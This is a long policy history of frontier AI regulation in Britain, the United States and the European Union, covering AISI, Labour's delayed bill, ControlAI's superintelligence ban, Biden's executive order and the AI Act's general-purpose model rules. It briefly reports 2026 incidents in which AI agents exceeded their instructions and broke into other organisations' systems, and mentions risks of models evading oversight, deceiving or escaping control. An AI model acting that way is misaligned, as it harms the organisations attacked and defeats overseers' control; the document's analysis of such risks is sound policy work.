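| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, with little on catastrophic risk | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits, with voluntary initiatives | Neither the United States nor China, which both signed |

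The Seoul summit was the high point for safety. The signatories agreed that models should not have certain capabilities without suitable safeguards, and as Ilott and Leung note, the text singled out help with chemical and biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. The next task was to define thresholds for these capabilities that models could be tested against. AISI was working on this with companies and other governments in late 2024, but the Paris summit produced no such thresholds.

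France wanted to attract investment. The US vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech in Paris to attack excessive regulation, so the American refusal to sign the summit declaration was no surprise. Britain also refused, but said this was because the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. That explanation is harder to take at face value because Britain was courting the new administration in Washington at the time. India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. Inviting more countries made the summits more representative, but most of the new participants had more pressing concerns than the dangers of models they did not build.

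On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Weapons and cyberattacks were already at the centre of AISI's work, and it continued to study loss of control, so the change was less of a retreat from catastrophic risk than many people thought. People concerned with bias and other social harms, which ministers had included in AISI's original four areas, had more to lose.

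### The bill that did not appear

By February 2024 even Sunak's government accepted that countries would eventually have to legislate on AI, once they understood the risks better. Labour promised to legislate sooner. Its manifesto for the July 2024 election committed it to binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for a session of Parliament, the new Labour government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" but announced no AI bill.

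In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would come within the next year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make AISI independent. Ilott and Leung, writing that month as though the matter was settled, called the statutory footing a critical step towards the power AISI needed.

The government's priorities then shifted toward growth, the main theme of an AI action plan that ministers adopted in January 2025. Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who had been vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, wrote the plan. In February the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June, Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, after the House of Lords had fought the government for months over whether AI companies could train on artists' work without permission.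 Adding such a contentious issue to a narrow safety bill was likely to delay it further.

The session ended without either version. In a Lords debate on January 8, 2026, a peer complained that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed rules without knowing what they were (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In May, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, was still offering "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. This had been Sunak's policy in March 2023, though Narayan belonged to a different party. In a debate on June 4, Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, gave a blunt explanation: the United States fears falling behind China, and Britain fears impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

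Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and brought Narayan into the cabinet as AI minister. At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said the country lacked the power stations and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, who thought the minister was overstating the law. Copyright law doesn't ban training in Britain, though a developer that trains on unlicensed work there risks a lawsuit from the owners. Even a ban would not protect British hospitals and ministries from harm by a model trained in California.

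In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave another reason when he told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

The official reason for not legislating has changed almost every year, so it is hard to believe that any single reason was decisive. Throughout, every government since 2023 has hoped that AI would revive a sluggish economy, and the companies that build the leading models have almost all been foreign. Reynolds's reason is probably the most revealing because it describes a problem in AISI's design. The institute is useful only while companies voluntarily give it access to their models, so ministers hesitate to pass a law that would require that access.

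It is uncertain whether companies would withhold their models from Britain. They still do business in California under SB 53, but most of them are based there, the law does not require permission for a release, and Britain is a much smaller market than the United States. A duty to report incidents would be unlikely to drive a company away, though a British licence that delayed a worldwide release might do so.

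### Attempts from the back benches

With no government AI bill to amend, MPs who wanted stronger measures used other parliamentary openings, including the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services. Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI, a campaign group that has briefed many parliamentarians on extinction risk, to propose an amendment to the bill that they called a "kill switch". According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

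ControlAI said the amendment could put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The definition would cover systems able to act on their own to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Because it describes a disaster, an official could hardly use it to decide whether a particular model qualifies before the disaster happens. SB 53's compute threshold is crude, but a company can check whether it has crossed it. A British kill switch would also do nothing about a dangerous system running on servers in Virginia. It would help mainly if attackers or runaway agents were using British machines.

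On September 8, 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill's text (ControlAI, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*) would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK, and would create powers to monitor and control the work leading up to it. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a parallel effort in the US Congress.

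The government declined to back the ban. Sobel had proposed it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short speech in favour of a new law but very little parliamentary time to pass it, and such bills rarely succeed. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks.

Sobel's campaign may have added to the pressure, but ministers had already begun to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Over the summer, agents belonging to several developers had gone beyond their instructions, and some had broken into other organisations' systems. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after one of these incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On September 7,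 the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan told Parliament about the incidents and the government's response (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He also cited AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could finish reliably had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. By September 23, in a letter to another committee, Narayan (2026) was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" open.

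### Defences in October, ten gaps in November

The government announced its first substantial package on October 12. The Cabinet Office, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said that two pilots using frontier AI had already helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government computer systems, and that it would extend the pilots. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would plan for a major incident involving AI agents, which might spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Ministers would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. They would also explore changes to the cyber bill to protect hospitals and utilities from emerging AI risks, including loss of control.

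Nearly all of these measures protect the potential victims of AI rather than restricting its developers. This is easier for a British government, which controls British hospitals but not OpenAI. Better defences are worth having anyway, because they also help against human attackers. Narayan could only advise developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The measures on incident reporting and the cyber bill were also commitments to consider action, with the details to follow.

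The next day the Commons business committee began a long inquiry by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, as it recounts in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report followed five weeks later, on November 18. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety:

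1. There is no agreed definition of acceptable harm, and there are no thresholds for risk.
2. The state has no legal power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release are insufficient.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
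7. The government cannot restrict a model's deployment or halt it.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The first gap remained after the 2024 Seoul summit, where governments agreed that some capabilities were unacceptable without safeguards. The second, third and fifth exist because companies' cooperation with AISI is voluntary. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access or disclosure of incidents. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe; at present, the company's view prevails.

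The fourth gap is newer and may be the most serious. AISI's founders assumed that the important moment was a model's release. But if developers use an unreleased model to build the next one, a loss of control could start inside the company, and a test shortly before release would come too late.

Filling all ten gaps would move Britain several steps up the scale from statements to licensing. Incident reporting alone would bring it close to California, and a power to halt deployment would take it well beyond. The committee recommended action on every gap, along with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Its members were Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, so support for these ideas now extended beyond a campaign group. As a select committee, however, it could not require the government to act.

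### A convention for 2027, and whether to draft it early

On November 29 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister a warning, which AISI published as the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of it aloud to a Commons committee the next day. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also thought there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

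Burnham told MPs that he had intervened because of AISI, other leaders and talks with the laboratories, where some people were themselves worried. He also mentioned a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a jump in AI-assisted attacks, with more reported in November than in the previous six months combined. With so many pressures at once, nobody can say how much the letter contributed. The episode does show that a testing institute can prompt government action without legal powers. Sunak had set up AISI as an early warning system, and three years later a prime minister from another party credited him for it and acted on its warning within a day. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement among experts about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

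Burnham's response was mainly international. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
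- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

At home, he created a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, and cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and protecting public services.

The business committee wants more than a compact. It recommended a convention on AI safety and asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. A convention is normally a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, whereas G20 leaders usually issue political statements that all of them can accept. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will put international agreement ahead of a domestic law. Britain does not chair the G20 leaders' meeting until November 2027, so a British law is unlikely before 2028 if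 the government keeps to that order. Burnham said that the world could not wait that long to act.

Researchers at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, have proposed that governments draft AI agreements before a crisis, so that a text is ready when leaders suddenly want one. The atomic case supports this proposal, since Oppenheimer's panel had only weeks to write its plan and based part of it on denaturing, which never worked. Kingdon's account also supports it, because policy windows close quickly.

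Britain has its own successful example of legislating before a technology arrives. In a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer recalled Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which in 1984 proposed a ban on experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days. Parliament made the ban law in 1990, and other countries adopted the same limit. Laboratories could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long until 2016, so the law was in place 26 years before it was needed.

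The embryo rule, however, was unusually easy to agree on. The 14-day limit was clear, and in 1984 it did not restrict scientists' work, because they could not yet reach it. AI developers are already close to the lines that governments might draw, and they would give up a great deal by stopping there. Governments have also failed so far to say where those lines are. Even a finished draft does not remove a conflict of interest. Stalin still wanted a bomb, although the Acheson–Lilienthal plan was detailed and fairly thoughtful.

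Early drafting is therefore most likely to help with agreements that rival states could accept out of self-interest, such as a duty to warn one another when an AI agent escapes its developer's control, or a list of officials to call when it does. States could agree to these without sharing a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Such agreements are also easy to prepare, and governments could test them in exercises before 2027. A treaty limiting what companies may build would have to specify which test result obliges a developer to stop and who decides when a model has reached it. Those thresholds have been missing since Seoul.

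## The Biden administration, 2023–2025: an executive order and its repeal

President Joe Biden's staff took up AI in the same spring as Rishi Sunak's and for much the same reason, the success of ChatGPT, but they chose to act through an executive order. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It gave the US government a legal right to know what the largest developers were training, which the British government still lacks, but the order lasted less than fifteen months.

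### How the White House became alarmed

In early April 2023, an aide in the Oval Office asked ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling about the Delaware River into a Bruce Springsteen song. Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* reports that Biden was wowed and that, before the meeting ended, he reminded his senior advisers that AI should be a top priority. He also watched deepfake videos of himself that month, according to Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*. When asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (quoted in Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023)).

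Some of his staff were already worried. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI strategy, suspected the public was not alarmed enough. That spring he invited in Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues (*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*). Senior officials began meeting on AI two or three times a week. In May Biden dropped in on a meeting with the heads of the leading AI companies and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". In June he met academics in San Francisco to hear from people outside the industry. Diamond found that officials were also thinking of social media, which Washington had failed to regulate early.

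Biden's staff had been working on AI for months by July, when a *Mission: Impossible* sequel in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine reached cinemas. Biden watched it at Camp David, and Reed told Fortune (2023) that the president "saw plenty more to worry about". The film can only have added to a concern he already had, although a popular story treats it as the source.

The most specific catastrophic fear was about biological weapons. In March 2023 the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, warned a Senate committee that AI could help people design advanced biological weapons (Matheny, 2023). That September Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, went further and told senators that existing models could already help terrorists carry out an attack that would cause a pandemic (*Preparing the Federal Response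 to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). The evidence for this was weak. RAND later had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and in January 2024 it reported no significant difference between their plans. But the worry was about future models, and it still had a large effect on the executive order.

### Fifteen companies' promises

The White House started with voluntary commitments, which it could get quickly. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight of them. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to guard unreleased model weights against theft.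 They also agreed to share information about risks, make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and publish what their models could and could not do. The last two promises were to study AI's harms to society and to build AI for problems such as disease.

These rules were non-binding, as Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) notes. The closest thing to enforcement was the Federal Trade Commission's general power to pursue companies that deceive consumers. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best then in use, which exempted everything already on sale, including GPT-4. The rules gave officials no right to examine a model and did not require companies to hold one back, whatever its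 test results.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action, and the executive order was supposed to be the next step.

### What the order required of developers

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It cannot create a regulator with new powers over companies, so the Biden administration needed an existing law to support the duties it wanted to impose. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies.

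The full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It told the commerce secretary to require reports, within 90 days, from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company could not escape the definition by adding safeguards. It had to report:

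- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protecting them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done to make the model safer.

Until the government wrote its own testing standards, the third item covered whatever tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real events, and self-replication. A company that had run none had no results to report. Officials could not delay a release if they disliked what they read. On the scale from statements to a halt, this was a duty to disclose to the government, but not to the public.

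### Which models were above the line

Until the commerce secretary set other criteria, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as

6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. (In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count.)

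Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, operations. That is a little over a third of the threshold, so one of the largest openly available models of its day was exempt. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold.

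Alstott had described the 10^26 threshold as several times higher than any system yet made had reached. Based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the first known model to exceed it was probably xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the order's repeal. The reporting duty also covered planned training, so officials could have learned of such models well before release.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and the start-up EvolutionaryScale soon crossed it. The company used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024. That is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

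Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the precision then usual for training. A cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at realistic speeds.

Compute is a poor measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. The order allowed for this by requiring the commerce secretary to update the compute thresholds regularly. The initial thresholds were high enough to exempt nearly every company.

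### RAND's part in the drafting

Alstott had proposed 10^26 in his Senate testimony six weeks before Biden signed the order. In December 2023, *Politico* reported that he and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contains the reporting requirement.

Much of the criticism concerned money and beliefs. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reports, citing *Politico*, that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. One gift of $10.5 million, made in the same month as the order, was for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The foundation supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most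 good and has made AI catastrophe one of its main concerns. The movement's critics think this draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Matheny also sat on the trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board. One researcher told *Politico* that RAND had moved from technical assistance to an "influence operation" (quoted in Liberty Nation).

In September 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter from Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, demanding an account of RAND's role. He argued that the order protected established AI companies and that it contained all six of Alstott's recommendations.

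RAND replied that this was its ordinary work. A spokesperson told Fox News (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had supplied expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND centre on biological and emerging threats, told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone experienced in the field was likely to have met them. He also pointed out that the companies had already promised in July to protect model weights.

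Cruz overstated how closely the order matched Alstott's recommendations. Alstott's third recommendation was to have independent assessors examine frontier models before, during and after training, as aviation officials review rocket launches, and to allow unsafe models to be held back. Section 4 of the order includes neither measure. Alstott also wanted to require developers to keep their models secure, whereas the order only required them to report how they did so. He had suggested that clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips be reported, but the order set a threshold about ten times as high. It adopted his proposals on DNA synthesis mainly as a condition of federal research funding.

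RAND therefore seems to have had a large influence on the order's design and much less on its strength. The reporting duty fell on the big developers and spared their smaller rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the order served the big developers. The concern about access is more serious. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House until 2022, and few other experts could have handed officials a usable draft. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny had also brought in Ben Buchanan, later Biden's special adviser on AI, from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy also funded. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that President Trump had used the same hiring law.

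### A testing institute with little money

Section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing dangerous models, but did not mention a new institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on November 1, 2023, and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST.

The institute had no power to regulate, and Congress gave it only about $10 million for its first year, while Britain had launched its taskforce with £100 million. Nover reports in *Biden preaches AI safety* that in February 2024 the government set up a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other groups to advise the institute. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Late in the year, the institute and Britain's AISI jointly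 tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The institute had met suspicion early on. In December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, complained that NIST was planning research grants for the institute without open competition, and that AI safety research often failed to provide evidence for its claims. Two people quoted in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* said RAND was one of the intended recipients. NIST said it had made no decisions and was exploring a competitive process.

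### What the agencies finished

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that her department was preparing to survey developers under the Defense Production Act (Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024)). In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed more than 100 of the order's tasks on schedule. The table shows where the tasks most relevant to catastrophic risk stood when Biden left office.

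| Task | Deadline in the order | Position in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers report on large models | 90 days | Commerce ran a pilot survey and proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024, but never finished it |
| Propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | 90 days | Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but never finished it |
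| Assess how AI could aid chemical, biological and nuclear threats | 180 days | Homeland Security delivered its report in April 2024 |
| Set out how DNA suppliers should screen orders | 180 days | The White House science office published a framework in April 2024 |
| Write guidance on testing and risk | 270 days | NIST published a guide to generative AI in July 2024; its guidance on misuse of dual-use models was still a draft |
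| Report on models with public weights | 270 days | Commerce advised monitoring them but not restricting them, in July 2024 |
| Propose a national security memorandum on AI | 270 days | Biden signed one in October 2024 |

The agencies were good at producing reports and guidance, which they could issue on their own authority. They did not finish the two rules that would have put lasting duties on companies. Such rules have to go through public consultation and legal review, and the proposed rule on developers' reports came only four months before the end of Biden's term.

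### Undone in an afternoon

The order didn't need a vote in Congress, so Biden could issue it while legislators were still holding hearings, and his successor could cancel it without a vote. A RAND paper warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. That July, the Republican platform promised to cancel the order.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office (Fortune, 2025). It was item (ggg) in a long list of Biden's actions that he cancelled in a single order (Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

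A finished reporting rule would have been harder to remove. An agency normally has to consult again and give reasons before it withdraws a regulation, and companies or campaigners can challenge the withdrawal in court. But Congress can strike down recent rules by a simple majority, and Republicans controlled both chambers, so a rule completed in Biden's last months might not have survived either.

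The voluntary commitments remained in place after the repeal, because the companies had made them separately and no regulation had replaced them. NIST's published guidance remained available. According to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026), a pilot programme launched in 2024 that gives researchers access to computing power also survived, as did the AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on agencies' own use of AI, and in May Trump ordered a revision of the DNA screening framework.

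The compute threshold also outlived the order, because California's legislators put the same figure, 10^26 operations, into SB 53. In Washington, some of the order's other ideas came back sooner than either party expected. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had rejected.

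## The European Union, 2021–2026: adding general-purpose models to the AI Act

The European Union has a binding law on the most capable AI models. Britain has postponed a similar law, and the United States had only an executive order. The European Commission originally intended its AI Act, proposed in April 2021, to regulate particular uses of AI. Amendments later added rules for general-purpose models, and three governments nearly removed these rules in November 2023.

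### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and marking exams, and required the makers of those systems to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbot makers had to ensure that users were told they were talking to a machine. The proposal added no requirements for most other software.

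The scheme assumed that every system had an intended purpose. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had none, since the same model could write advertisements or rank job applicants. If a firm had built a recruitment tool on GPT-3, the proposal would have placed almost all the legal duties on that firm, even though OpenAI knew far more about how the model worked.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, pointed out this gap in its comments to the Commission in August 2021. National governments, which amend EU laws through the Council, took up the subject that autumn, when Slovenia chaired the Council and proposed largely exempting general-purpose systems. The following spring, France held the chair and proposed applying many of the high-risk duties to them. Ministers agreed on a version of France's proposal on December 6, 2022. ChatGPT had been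 released only six days earlier, so it is very unlikely to have been the reason.

ChatGPT had much more effect on the European Parliament, which had not yet settled its position. In April 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, joined ten other members in promising rules for very powerful AI. The Parliament's text, adopted in June by 499 votes to 28, put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", who would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, however their customers used the model.

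Experts who disagreed about the dangers of AI wanted much the same amendment to the AI Act. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which focuses on present harms and corporate power, published a brief with more than 50 researchers and organisations arguing that the Act must cover general-purpose AI. Stix and Maas had feared that quarrels between the two sides would reduce the influence of both. In this case both sides could support the same text for different reasons, which suggests that agreeing on a remedy can matter more than agreeing on the problem.

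The history fits Kingdon's account fairly well. Officials already had a proposal when ChatGPT drew attention to the problem, but it still tied a developer's duties to high-risk uses. The idea of regulating a model for its own capabilities came later.

### The dispute of November 2023

By October 2023 negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission had roughly agreed on tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most capable models. On November 10, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's officials walked out of the meeting. About a week later the three governments circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish descriptions of their models and follow a code of conduct, initially with no penalties for breaking it. The law itself would apply to uses of AI, as in the 2021 proposal.

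Two young companies had lobbied for this. Mistral had been founded in Paris that spring, and Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced about $500 million in funding, which the German economy minister had publicly welcomed. Both argued that the EU should regulate products built on models rather than the models themselves, because rules for models would burden European start-ups trying to catch up with American firms.

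Many harms depend on how somebody uses a model, but only the developer can inspect the model's training or remove its ability to help with a cyberattack, which a firm building a recruitment tool cannot do. Start-ups do have fewer lawyers than Google, but duties confined to the largest models would have exempted both companies, at least at first.

The effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from what ministers already wanted. Days after the final deal, President Macron said that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in the company. This annoyed members of the Parliament, who had heard for months that weaker rules would protect an independent European competitor.

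The paper appeared as OpenAI's board was dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Benifei said the episode showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements. The Parliament elections due in June 2024 probably mattered more, because failing to agree in December might have left the whole Act to a new set of politicians. Governments also wanted concessions on police use of facial recognition, which they were negotiating in the same session.

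Negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after three days of talks. The Parliament kept binding duties for models, while the governments won a high threshold for the strictest duties, lighter treatment for many open models, and a code of practice that companies could use to show compliance. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

### What the law means by systemic risk

The negotiators replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and created a category for models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

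The definition covers more than catastrophic risk. The examples most relevant to catastrophic risk are in the preamble and include help with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Unlike California's SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths. That leaves companies less certain about what the definition includes, but it allowed politicians worried about discrimination and those worried about loss of control to vote for the same text.

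The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations. Biden's order counted operations in the same way but set the threshold ten times higher. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times the European threshold but fell below the American one. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of training, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. When the negotiators chose the threshold, probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act.

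All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document how the model works. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
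- report serious incidents, and what it is doing about them, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

These duties also apply to American and Chinese companies. The Act's scope clause, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's annotated copy of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

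The AI Office, a part of the Commission set up in 2024, enforces them. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, gain access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) give it more power than Britain's AISI has. Officials may ask for a model's weights and source code, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. They may also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch what they test.

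In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. This power is still weaker than licensing, because officials must find a reason before they can stop a release.

### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act does not explain how to assess a risk such as loss of control. The AI Office left much of this guidance to a Code of Practice and, unusually, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Almost a thousand people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups took part from September 2024. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of his vice-chairs, had been the British government's only frontier AI researcher in 2023. The same few specialists were therefore supplying policy options to several governments.

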